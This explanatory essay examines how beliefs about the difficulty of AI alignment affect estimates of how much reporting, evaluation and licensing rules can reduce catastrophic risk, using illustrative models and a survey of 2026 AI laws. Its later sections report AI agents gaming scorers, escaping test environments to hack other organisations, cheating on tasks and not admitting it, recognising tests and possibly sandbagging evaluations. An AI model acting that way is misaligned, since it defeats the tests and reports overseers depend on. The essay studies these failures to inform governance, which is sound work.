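# How beliefs about the difficulty of AI alignment shape estimates of what AI governance can achieve

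## What do the two sides disagree about?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and agreements that governments and companies use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Part of the field deals with AI catastrophe, where AI causes an outcome such as human extinction, mass death or the permanent loss of human control. Nobody can measure how likely such a catastrophe is, so researchers and forecasters estimate the probability by judgement, and surveys and forecasting panels have collected many of these estimates. Some experts have also tried to estimate how much a particular policy would lower the probability, and their estimates differ widely.

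Suppose a proposed law would require companies to get a licence before training the largest AI models, and only companies that pass a safety evaluation could get one. Two imaginary experts, Ana and Marek, agree about what the law would require and whether companies would obey it. Both think the chance of AI catastrophe is 20% without the law. Ana thinks the law would reduce that chance to 19%, while Marek thinks it would reduce it to 12%.

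One proposed explanation is that they disagree about how hard it is to build AI that does what people intend. Ana thinks nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so the licensing office would have nothing reliable to test for. Marek thinks either that companies mostly know what to do but skip it because they are in a hurry, or that the main danger is criminals using the systems. A licensing office could do something about either problem.

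### The terms of the dispute

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a faulty program, an aligned agent fixes it, while a misaligned one might delete the tests that reveal the fault and then report success. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a more troubling example, in which a system confidently gives answers it knows are wrong and the people checking them don't catch the errors.

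Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as when a hacker uses a model to help attack a power grid. Racing is competition between companies or states that leads them to skip safety work they could have done. For example, a company whose test for hidden misbehaviour takes three months might learn that a rival will launch in one month, skip the test, and release its model.

A mandate legally requires AI developers to report, test or hold a licence, but lets development continue. For example, California's law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, usually by international agreement. An example would be a treaty requiring the United States and China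 to stop training larger models and let inspectors into each other's data centres. A mandate could also amount to a halt if a licensing office refused every application.

Leverage is how much a policy changes the probability of catastrophe, compared with the same world without the policy. Ana thinks the licensing law's leverage is 1 percentage point, and Marek thinks it is 8. Comparing the probability with that of the year before the law passed would not measure leverage, because if AI grows more dangerous every year, the probability may rise even if the law keeps it lower than it would otherwise have been.

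An absolute reduction is the number of percentage points by which a probability falls, and a relative reduction is that fall divided by the starting probability. A fall from 50% to 40% is an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points and a relative reduction of one fifth.

Ana and Marek both start from a risk of 20%, but real experts seldom start from the same number. If one expert starts at 50% and another at 5%, they can agree that a law would remove a fifth of the risk, yet the first will report a gain of 10 percentage points and the second a gain of 1. They would seem to disagree about the law when they actually disagree about how large the risk is without it.

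### How hard alignment is, and how much of the risk it accounts for

Alignment difficulty is how much time, effort and insight developers need before they can build highly capable AI without serious misalignment. It is easy to confuse with misalignment's share of the risk, which is the fraction of the total probability of catastrophe that comes from misaligned systems rather than from misuse or other causes. People who say they "worry about alignment" may mean that the problem is hard, that it accounts for most of the danger, or both.

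Two experts can attribute the same share of AI risk to misalignment and still disagree about how hard alignment is. Suppose one expert puts the total risk at 20%, with 15 percentage points from misaligned systems and 5 from misuse. Another puts it at 2%, with 1.5 points from misalignment and 0.5 from misuse. Misalignment accounts for three quarters of the risk in both estimates, but the second expert may well think that developers have nearly solved alignment.

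Misalignment's share can also change while the difficulty of alignment, and what people know about it, stays the same. If better defences against biological weapons cut the first expert's misuse figure from 5 points to 1, misalignment's share rises from 75% to about 94%.

An expert can also believe that alignment is very hard and that misalignment accounts for only a small share of the total risk from AI. The expert might expect AI to help somebody build a devastating weapon years before any system is capable enough to escape human control, or might expect developers to recognise how hard the problem is and wait until they have solved it. Conversely, an expert might think alignment is fairly easy but still attribute most of a modest total risk to misalignment, because they expect companies to neglect alignment and good defences to limit misuse.

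Dividing the risk into shares is itself less clean than these figures suggest. Shah and colleagues sort severe harms from AI into four areas, according to what drives them:

- misuse, where the user is the adversary;
- misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend;
- mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing it, such as an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance;
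- structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works when there is no adversary. They also warn that these areas overlap. In one of their examples, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that define the model. The resulting catastrophe could be classified as either misuse or misalignment, so two experts who expect the same future could attribute different shares of the risk to each.

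Legislators have not separated misuse from misalignment either. The California statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Ana and Marek's 20% is for far larger catastrophes. The statute's definition includes incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, which is misuse, and incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, which will usually be misalignment. An expert estimating the leverage of such a law has to judge its effect on both.

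### Where racing fits

Racing is one reason AI developers skip safety work they could have done. The harm then comes through a misaligned system or a model that criminals can easily exploit. Racing therefore contributes to a catastrophe through misalignment or misuse, much as speeding contributes to road deaths through head injuries. Asking experts whether racing, misuse or misalignment worries them most wrongly treats racing as a separate danger.

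Racing looks at first as though it belongs among the structural risks, and Shah and colleagues do warn of a "race to the bottom on safety", which they hope shared standards will prevent. Their definition of a structural risk is narrow, though. It takes in only harms that a change in one person's behaviour, in one system's alignment or in one system's safety controls would not have prevented. If a company in a hurry releases a misaligned system and the system causes a disaster, then aligning that system would have prevented the disaster. By this definition the harm is misalignment, and the race is part of the explanation of how it came about. (The case is less clear if a rival's system would have done the same thing a month later.)

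Racing can make developers less willing to accept a safety tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance involved in making a system safe. A company with no close rival can accept a six-month delay, but one whose rival is three months behind may decide that it can't.

A person can consistently believe that alignment is very hard and that racing is the main driver of the risk. One person might think that aligning a highly capable system would take ten years of careful work, that humanity could do it given that time, and that competition will allow only two years. Another might think that the work would take six months and that competition will allow one month. Both would call racing the main problem, but they would expect different results from a rule that gave developers six more months, because that is all the time the second person thinks the work needs and only a small part of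 what the first thinks it needs.

Racing explains only the neglect of work that somebody knows how to do, or could learn to do in the time a slower pace would give. If no amount of work by human researchers would succeed, ending the race would only postpone the catastrophe. This matters even if few people hold so extreme a view, because the closer someone comes to it, the less of the danger they can attribute to haste.

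### The claim in its simple form

The claim is that the harder people think alignment is, the less they expect mandates to lower the chance of catastrophe. People who think alignment is unsolved and very hard should expect little from reporting, evaluation or licensing rules, while people who blame racing and misuse should expect more. If the claim is right, alignment difficulty is a crux, meaning that changing a person's belief about it would change their conclusion. For example, if Ana became convinced that alignment is easy, her estimate of 19% should move towards Marek's 12%.

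The claim covers only mandates, not halts on development. Someone who thinks alignment needs decades of work may expect almost nothing from a reporting rule but a great deal from a treaty that stops development for decades. The much broader claim that pessimists about alignment are also pessimists about governance is therefore probably false.

Even in this form, the claim sets belief in hard alignment against belief in racing and misuse, as if they were opposite ends of one scale. But a person can hold both beliefs, for example by thinking that alignment will take ten years and that competition leaves only two years to do it. The simple form of the claim doesn't predict what that person will expect from a licensing law.

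The claim that governance has little leverage if alignment is hard needs testing both as an argument and as a description of what experts believe. The first question is whether the conclusion follows from the premise, and what further assumptions it requires. The second is whether experts who think alignment is harder expect mandates to achieve less. Answering that requires elicited estimates, which are probabilities that people give in answer to a defined question.

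The reasoning could be sound even if the experts' answers show no such pattern, perhaps because experts who think alignment is hard also imagine a tougher law when they hear the word "licensing". Or the pattern could be real but have another cause, such as a belief that very capable AI is only a couple of years away, which would make a person pessimistic about both alignment and legislation.

### The mandates in force in late 2026

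The strongest mandate now in force is the European Union's AI Act. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and requires providers of the most advanced ones to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, cyber offence and biological incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, seek access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and ask for a model's withdrawal or recall. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So far the Commission has used these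 powers lightly. In the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations but had sent the companies only requests for information, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

In the United States, the duties come from state laws. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It requires large developers to report incidents, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. New York's similar law starts on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has gone further and will require a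 yearly audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe as a first among the states in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit requirement does not begin until 2028.

The United States does not yet have a federal standard, but Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think the November midterm elections could bring one (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). In September, Stan reported on a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Of these measures, the draft bill comes closest to the law Ana and Marek were reading. Neither the EU's Act nor California's statute requires a developer to obtain a licence before training or releasing a model.

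## Why would harder alignment make a policy worth less?

Ana and Marek's licensing law could lower the risk from misaligned AI in two ways. It could make companies use safety methods they already have, or it could delay them while researchers look for methods that nobody has yet. Hard alignment changes these two effects differently, so a simple model of each is useful. The numbers in both models are illustrations, not estimates of real risk.

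### Making companies use the methods they have

The shares model splits the total risk into three parts:

- misuse;
- preventable misalignment, which known methods would prevent if developers took care;
- unsolved misalignment, which no known method prevents.

The law's relative reduction of the whole risk is each part's share of that risk multiplied by the cut within that part, added up across the parts. Suppose the law cuts the risk from misuse by 40%, from preventable misalignment by 50%, and from unsolved misalignment by only 5%. The last figure is low because the licensing office has no reliable test for unsolved misalignment and will only occasionally refuse a system that has it. Ana thinks most of the danger is unsolved misalignment, and Marek thinks most of it is misuse and preventable misalignment.

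| Illustration | Cut by the law | Ana's share of the risk | Ana's reduction | Marek's share of the risk | Marek's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40% | 10% | 4% | 40% | 16% |
| Preventable misalignment | 50% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Unsolved misalignment | 5% | 80% | 4% | 20% | 1% |
| Whole risk | | 100% | 13% | 100% | 37% |

If both start from a risk of 20%, Ana expects the law to bring it down to 17.4% and Marek expects 12.6%. They agree about how well the law works against each kind of danger, so their estimates differ only because they assign different shares of the risk to each kind.

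But someone who thinks alignment is unsolved will usually also think that catastrophe is more likely. Suppose Ana puts the risk at 50% without the law and Marek puts it at 10%. Ana expects the law to remove 6.5 percentage points of risk, and Marek expects 3.7. The ranking has reversed, although Ana still thinks the law removes a much smaller fraction of the risk.

Ana's 50% consists of 5 percentage points of misuse, 5 of preventable misalignment and 40 of unsolved misalignment. Marek's 10% consists of 4, 4 and 2 points respectively. They nearly agree about the dangers that the law handles well, but Ana's estimate includes 38 more points of risk from unsolved misalignment, which the law barely reduces. The law therefore removes a smaller share of her total risk without achieving any less.

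Harder alignment can lower a law's absolute value by reducing how much of the danger known methods can prevent, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose Marek learns that the safety methods he trusted stop working on very capable systems. He moves the 4 points of risk he had counted as preventable misalignment to unsolved misalignment, and the law's value to him falls from 3.7 points to 1.9.

Hard alignment also lowers the law's absolute value if the same world can suffer more than one catastrophe. The shares model assigns each catastrophe a single cause, but a world that escapes a man-made plague may still lose control of its AI systems a year later. Suppose a law halves a 10% chance of a misuse catastrophe. If there is a separate 10% chance of a misalignment catastrophe, the law lowers the total risk from 19% to 14.5%. If the chance from misalignment is 80%, the law lowers the total only from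 82% to 81%, because misaligned AI ruins most of the worlds that the law saves from misuse.

The shares model also shows why the share of risk someone attributes to misalignment is a poor guide to how much they expect a law to reduce the risk. Suppose a third expert, Ines, attributes 10% of the risk to misuse, 80% to preventable misalignment and 10% to unsolved misalignment. She would probably say her main worry is racing. She and Ana both attribute 90% of the risk to misalignment, but Ines expects the law to remove 44.5% of the total risk, while Ana expects it to remove 13%.

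These results depend heavily on the assumption that licensing would cut unsolved misalignment by only 5%. If the licensing office could cut it by 30%, perhaps by refusing a licence whenever a company couldn't show that its system was safe, Ana's relative reduction would rise to 33% and Marek's to 42%, and most of their disagreement would vanish. The argument that hard alignment makes licensing weak therefore depends on the office usually approving systems that nobody knows how to make safe.

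### Buying time to find new methods

The time model deals with delay. In this model, alignment succeeds if the time researchers need to solve it is shorter than the time they have before companies build very capable AI.

Nobody knows how much time the work needs, so each person has a range of guesses around a median, the figure they think the true value is equally likely to be above or below. The range is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so someone whose median is one year thinks the work is as likely to need more than ten years as less than a tenth of a year (about five weeks). If the standard deviation is one power of ten, that person gives about a two-thirds chance that the work needs between five weeks and ten years.

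If T is the time available and M is the median time needed, the chance of success is Φ(log₁₀(T/M)), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. With one year available and a median need of 100 years, T/M is 0.01 and its logarithm is −2, so the chance of success is about 2%.

| Illustration: median time needed | Success with 1 year | With 2 years | With 10 years | With 100 years |
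|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 84% | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 year | 50% | 62% | 84% | 98% |
| 100 years | 2% | 4.5% | 16% | 50% |

A policy's value is how much it reduces the chance of failure. The next table shows that reduction in percentage points, with the relative reduction in brackets.

| Illustration: median time needed | Doubling the time | Ten times as much | A hundred times as much |
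|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 6 points (39%) | 14 points (86%) | 16 points (99%) |
| 1 year | 12 points (24%) | 34 points (68%) | 48 points (95%) |
| 100 years | 2 points (2%) | 14 points (14%) | 48 points (49%) |

The absolute gain from a modest delay is largest when alignment is moderately hard, so that the work might take a little longer than the time available. An extra year adds little if the work needs five weeks, because researchers will probably finish anyway, or if it needs a century, because the extra year will almost certainly not be enough. In this model, the gain from any delay peaks when the median time needed is the geometric mean of the time available with and without the delay, which is about 1.4 years for a delay that turns one year into two.

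Unlike the absolute gain, the relative gain from doubling the time falls steadily as alignment gets harder, from 39% to 24% to 2%. The simple claim about hard alignment and mandates therefore holds for relative reductions at every level of difficulty, but for absolute reductions only beyond the peak. Someone whose median estimate for the work is ten years gives alignment a 16% chance of success. An extra year would still add about 8 percentage points, more than the 6 it would add for the optimist who thinks the work needs five weeks.

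A very long delay is worth most to people who think alignment is moderately or very hard. Extending one year to a hundred adds 16 points for the optimist and 48 for each of the others. This hundredfold increase also shifts the peak gain, now 68 points, to people whose median estimate of the time needed is ten years. A long halt can therefore look valuable to someone who expects little from a mandate.

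### Where the shape of the curve comes from

The logarithmic scale needs a justification, since it produces most of these results. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt offers one in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which covers problems such as nuclear fusion and the design of machine superintelligence. He assumes that work on a problem achieves nothing until it passes some threshold, at which point the problem is completely solved. For many research problems nobody can place the threshold even to the nearest power of ten, so he spreads the uncertainty across powers of ten instead of across years or dollars.

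Cotton-Barratt simplifies the curve by making it flat, so that every doubling of total resources within the plausible range adds the same chance of success. If that range runs from a tenth of a year to a thousand years, each doubling of the time adds about 7.5 percentage points. The peak in the time model then becomes a plateau, with no gain for people whose whole range lies below the time already available or above the total time available with the delay.

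He counts a problem as deeply uncertain if no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. The time model's bell curve is slightly too narrow by this standard, because it puts 38% of the probability in the central tenfold range. Widening the standard deviation to 1.3 powers of ten would fix that. Doubling the time would then add 9 percentage points instead of 12 for someone whose median is one year, and 3.4 instead of 2.2 for someone whose median is a century. The peak would remain but be lower, and the pessimist would have slightly more reason to want the extra year.

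The steady fall in the relative gain is less certain. Cotton-Barratt also describes a Pareto curve, which suits somebody who knows almost nothing about a problem except that past work has not solved it. Under this curve, doubling the total work cuts the chance of failure by the same fraction however much work has already been done. The fraction depends on how thick the curve's tail is, meaning how much probability lies at enormous levels of difficulty. It is 29% for a shape parameter of 0.5 and only 7% for a parameter of 0.1, which gives a thicker tail. Someone who thinks alignment is harder because the tail is thicker will therefore still expect less from delay, but someone who thinks only that more work has been done and more remains may not.

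Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues for a curve of much the same shape in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In this dialogue about a fictional company that wants to build trading drones and gives little thought to their security, an investor hopes that good advice could raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are a million to one, advice that makes success five times as likely reduces them to 200,000 to one, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. A project with a 15% chance is worth helping, because the same sort of effort might raise it to 30% or even 80%.

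Making the odds five times better raises a 15% chance of success to 47%, a 50% chance to 83% and a 90% chance to 98%. These are gains of 32, 33 and 8 percentage points, so the gain is again largest near the middle of the curve. The same reasoning explains why extreme pessimists can blame little of the danger on racing. The expert remarks that if a competitor made the drone company hurry, its chance of success might fall by a factor of ten, but it would round to 0.0% both before and after.

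The argument assumes odds of a million to one but gives no reason to think the odds for alignment are anything like that. Someone who puts the chance of success at 5% is a pessimist by most standards, yet making the odds five times better would raise that estimate to 21%. Modest help is nearly worthless only if the chance of success is extremely small, and many people who call alignment very hard don't think the chance is that small.

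### How fast does safety improve during a delay?

In the time model, the median need determines both how likely failure is without a delay and how much the delay helps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats the two separately in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means, roughly, AI far more capable than people, and the risk in his model is that launching it kills everyone. If the risk of launching today is p₀, and safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the risk of launching after t years is p₀(1 − g)ᵗ.

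If safety improvements cut the risk by a fixed percentage each year, a year's delay removes the same fraction of the risk whatever the starting point. At 10% a year, a one-year delay lowers a 50% risk to 45% and a 5% risk to 4.5%. At only 1% a year, it lowers a 50% risk to 49.5%.

"Alignment is very hard" can mean two things, with different consequences for the value of a delay. The belief that an AI system built today would probably be catastrophic raises the absolute value of a delay but doesn't change its relative value, while the belief that research is progressing slowly lowers both. People often hold the two beliefs together, since slow progress is one reason to expect disaster. But someone could be alarmed about alignment and still optimistic about delay if they think the risk is high today mostly because few people have worked on the problem, and that a few years of serious effort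 would reduce it quickly.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) builds a model of regulation around the second belief. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The danger builds up over 18 months, as AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. Gan takes the scenario's risk figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and puts the chance of catastrophe without regulation at 75%. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start, with computing power held constant, lowers that chance to 40%. At that productivity, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger.

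Nobody has measured this productivity, as Gan stresses, so the results below use other values for it in Gan's formula and keep the risk without a pause at 75%.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a year's pause |
|---|---|
| Twice Gan's value | 17% |
| Gan's value | 40% |
| Half | 57% |
| A quarter | 67% |
| None | 76% |

All five cases start from the same level of danger. As research becomes less productive, the value of a pause falls at every step, in both absolute and relative terms, from 58 points to slightly below zero. In the time model, the value peaks in the middle because easy alignment also means that there is little risk to remove.

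Bostrom uses his formula to calculate how long humanity should wait before launching superintelligence, and his results follow a pattern like the time model's. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who starts from a 50% risk should launch at once if safety improves by 1% a year or less, because waiting would achieve too little. That person should wait 9.4 years if safety improves by 10% a year, but only 3.9 years at 50% and about one year at 99%, because faster progress finishes the work sooner.

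These waiting times don't measure leverage, because Bostrom weighs the risk from AI against the deaths from disease and old age that superintelligence might prevent, and he counts only the interests of people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would normally wait longer. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent. Anyone who shares that reaction can reject how Bostrom weighs these harms and still use his formula for the risk.

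Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He expects modest progress while researchers have only weaker systems to study, then a burst once they can examine the superintelligent system itself. In his worked scenarios, safety improves by 5% or 10% a year before superintelligence is technically ready. Once it is ready, the rate is 70% a year for about three and a half months, then 25% for a year, and slower after that. At these rates, a 1.3-year pause just before launch removes 48% of the risk, while 1.3 years of research at the earlier rate removes between 6% and 13%. How much an expert expects a law to achieve may therefore depend as much on when they imagine the delay happening as on how hard they think alignment is.

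Gan's results on timing support the opposite conclusion. A year's pause is worth most at the very start of the 18 months, because the knowledge it produces protects everything that follows. This holds whether productivity stays constant or triples over the period. A later pause is better only if the early knowledge also goes out of date. If productivity triples and half of the knowledge is lost over the period, the best time for the pause is just after month 9, but waiting until then increases the reduction in risk only from 45 points to 48.

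The conflict is mostly about how much researchers' productivity jumps when the real system arrives. Gan assumes it triples, while Bostrom's figures imply that it rises by a factor of 11 to 23. Neither has evidence for the size of the jump. Bostrom plausibly expects some jump because researchers learn more from examining a system than from guessing what it will be like, but we can't infer from this whether the factor should be 3 or 20.

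### When time is not the scarce input

The time model assumes that every year brings the same amount of progress, but Cotton-Barratt's argument is about resources, and the resources available each year can grow quickly. Suppose the effort going into alignment research doubles every year. A second year then adds twice as much work as the first, and the total triples. If someone thought the first year's work had a 50% chance of being enough, the extra year would raise that chance to 68%, compared with 62% under the time model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that current AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan cites this as a reason for optimism, but not as a number a regulator could rely on.

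Computing power could also be the bottleneck. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses 5% of its computing power for safety research. Moving all its computing power to safety gives that research 20 times as much but speeds up learning only by a factor of 2.7. The 2.7 follows from Gan's assumption of diminishing returns, and a scientist who thought large experiments were the main obstacle would choose a different figure. For that scientist, making companies devote more computing power to safety might be worth more than making them wait.

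Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests that the scarce resource may be people rather than time. The security expert says that careful work takes at least two more years or 50% longer, whichever is less. But the drone company's main obstacle is that the man in charge doesn't see the problem and would overrule any adviser who did, and two extra years would not change that. If alignment is similar, a law that only delays companies will disappoint even people who think the technical problem is only moderately hard.

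### When difficulty is not a single quantity

The time model also treats alignment as one problem with one threshold, but alignment could consist of several problems that researchers must all solve. Suppose there are five independent problems, each of which takes a median of one year to solve. The chance of solving all five is only 3% with one year available, 9% with two years, 42% with ten, and 89% with a hundred. Somebody who thinks every part of alignment is moderately hard should therefore be as pessimistic about a short delay as somebody who thinks alignment is one very hard problem, but more hopeful about a long delay. Two experts could also answer "How hard is alignment?" differently because one has a single part in mind and the other has all five.

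The parts may also differ in difficulty. Cotton-Barratt notes that one sub-question can account for nearly all the difficulty of a problem, so progress on the others helps very little. Visible progress in alignment research could then be a poor guide to how much time remains.

Some of the work may be predictable and slow. If checking that a system is safe takes at least three years, whatever methods researchers discover, then extending the available time from one year to two gains nothing, while extending it to four could gain a lot. This jump is lost if the chance of success is drawn as a smooth curve over time. It matters for legislation because a law that provides two-thirds of the necessary time may be almost worthless.

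Finally, the problem may have no solution. To account for this, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. Someone who thinks alignment has a 50% chance of being possible, with a median need of one year if it is, should halve every gain in the table's one-year row. The extra year is then worth 6 points instead of 12. No delay that eventually ends could bring that person's estimate of the risk below 50%.

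### When a pause wastes the time it buys

Both Gan and Bostrom warn that a delay can make matters worse. While a company waits, its existing systems keep running and may be dangerous. Gan puts the value of a month's pause at mA − w, where m is the fraction of later danger that a month of research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current system for another month. At the start of the 18 months, the existing system is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so the pause is clearly worthwhile. The value turns negative just before month 16, because by then the current system is dangerous and little later danger remains for research to reduce.

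If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can only add exposure to risk. Gan considers a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety research, stretching the 18 months to 30. If research is unproductive, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. This case counts most against the view that regulation is at least harmless, but it arises only if research is nearly useless, not merely slow.

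In Gan's scenario, a complete pause of one year at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company then passes through the dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that rapid advances are no more dangerous than gradual ones, but many people fear that they are. Bostrom writes that one way a pause could backfire is through a sudden leap afterwards, powered by the hardware and algorithms that accumulated in the meantime.

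His list includes several other ways a pause could fail that depend little on how hard alignment is. Companies might spend the time on paperwork that satisfies a regulator but doesn't reduce risk. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to accept another when they need it. An expert who thinks alignment needs two more years, but expects development to continue abroad, could reasonably expect less from a pause than one who thinks it needs ten and expects the pause to hold.

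## What do reporting, evaluation and licensing rules need in order to reduce risk?

The shares model assumed that Ana and Marek's licensing law would halve the risk from preventable misalignment but cut the risk from unsolved misalignment by only 5%. For the law to reduce either risk, every step must work, from imposing a legal duty to a company fixing a system or keeping it off the market. Reporting, evaluation and licensing rules tend to fail at different steps, and the difficulty of alignment affects some steps much more than others.

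### From an incident report to a safer system

A reporting rule prevents harm only if the developer notices a fault, the developer reports it, an official understands the report, somebody acts on it in time, and a remedy exists. Suppose each of the first four steps succeeds 80% of the time, so that somebody acts in time on 41% of faults. If known methods can fix 90% of faults, the rule leads to a repair in 37% of cases. If they can fix only 10%, it leads to a repair in 4%, even with the same law and equally good officials.

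Developers can't rely on an AI system to point out its own faults. Britain's AI Security Institute gave hacking tasks to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five took forbidden shortcuts. When researchers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

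Officials also have to work out why an incident happened. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that in July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. One official might conclude that OpenAI had sealed the test badly and ask for better containment, while another might conclude that OpenAI's training produces agents that break rules to get a high score and ask for changes to the training. The facts fit both explanations, so the office needs staff who can demand the training records and judge them.

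Those staff would also have to find the serious cases among the trivial ones. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users of AI agents. An AI classifier rated 41% of the incidents as negligible and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and reports that companies are legally required to file should be fewer and better documented.

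California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the risk framework that the developer has to publish. It is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the French non-profit SaferAI. Many of the promises in these frameworks would be hard to break. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing development. Between February and August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed "would" to "may" in several statements about its own actions. Fining companies for violating their own frameworks gives them a reason to make weaker commitments.

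If alignment is easy, reports mostly expose companies that neglected a known method, and those companies can fix the problem quickly. If alignment is moderately hard, reports are valuable mainly as information. Companies can learn from an incident elsewhere that a method has failed, and a run of incidents might persuade legislators to give researchers more time. If alignment is very hard, the only remedy is to stop, and a reporting rule alone gives nobody the power to stop a company. The rule could still help if reports led to a tougher law. Ana could reasonably value that chance, but it shrinks if the most dangerous systems can hide their faults, because their developers will have nothing to report.

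### Testing what a model can do

An evaluation rule reduces risk if the test result tracks the real danger and the rule requires someone to act on a bad result. Tests for misuse come closest to meeting the first condition. Shah and colleagues describe an approach in which researchers work out how an attacker could cause severe harm, then write proxy tasks to test for the abilities the attacker would need from the model. They decide in advance what score would make misuse plausible. If a model scores lower, the company can argue that the model is safe because it lacks those abilities.

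If the model scores higher, the company adds safeguards and asks a red team, people who play the attacker, to get past them. Real attackers may try harder than the red team, so Shah and colleagues suggest giving the team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They acknowledge that researchers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability but can't yet convert that into an overall level of risk.

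These tests are fairly reliable because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, whatever its motives. The adversary is also human, so other people can imitate what the adversary would do.

The scores can still be wrong in either direction. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined how 22 models performed on a set of hacking tasks. The average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when he excluded passes that involved cheating. A regulator who relied on the raw scores would have overestimated the models' hacking skill, though that mistake errs on the side of caution.

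Underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. Users may add tools or further training that give the model abilities it lacked during the test, and seven of the twelve company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed barely address this. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. The reliability of capability tests therefore depends partly on alignment, and anyone who expects future systems to be both misaligned and skilled at deception should trust low scores less.

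### Testing what a model would do

A test for hidden bad intentions has to establish why a model behaves well, and good behaviour can have more than one cause. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, but the two habits produce the same behaviour as long as the coin stays at that end.

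With a dangerous system, "moving the coin" would mean giving it a real opportunity to escape human control, which no responsible tester can do. Testers have to use simulated opportunities instead, and models sometimes recognise these as tests. In March, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). If a model can tell tests from real use, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

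Rare faults are difficult to find even in a model that can't recognise a test. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a million users who each give the model one task will see about 100 disasters. More testing solves that problem, but it doesn't help if the model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of being checked.

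Companies' formal risk assessments concentrate on capabilities. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's safety document for its latest models and lists biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement under its preparedness assessment. All three concern what a model could do or help someone else do.

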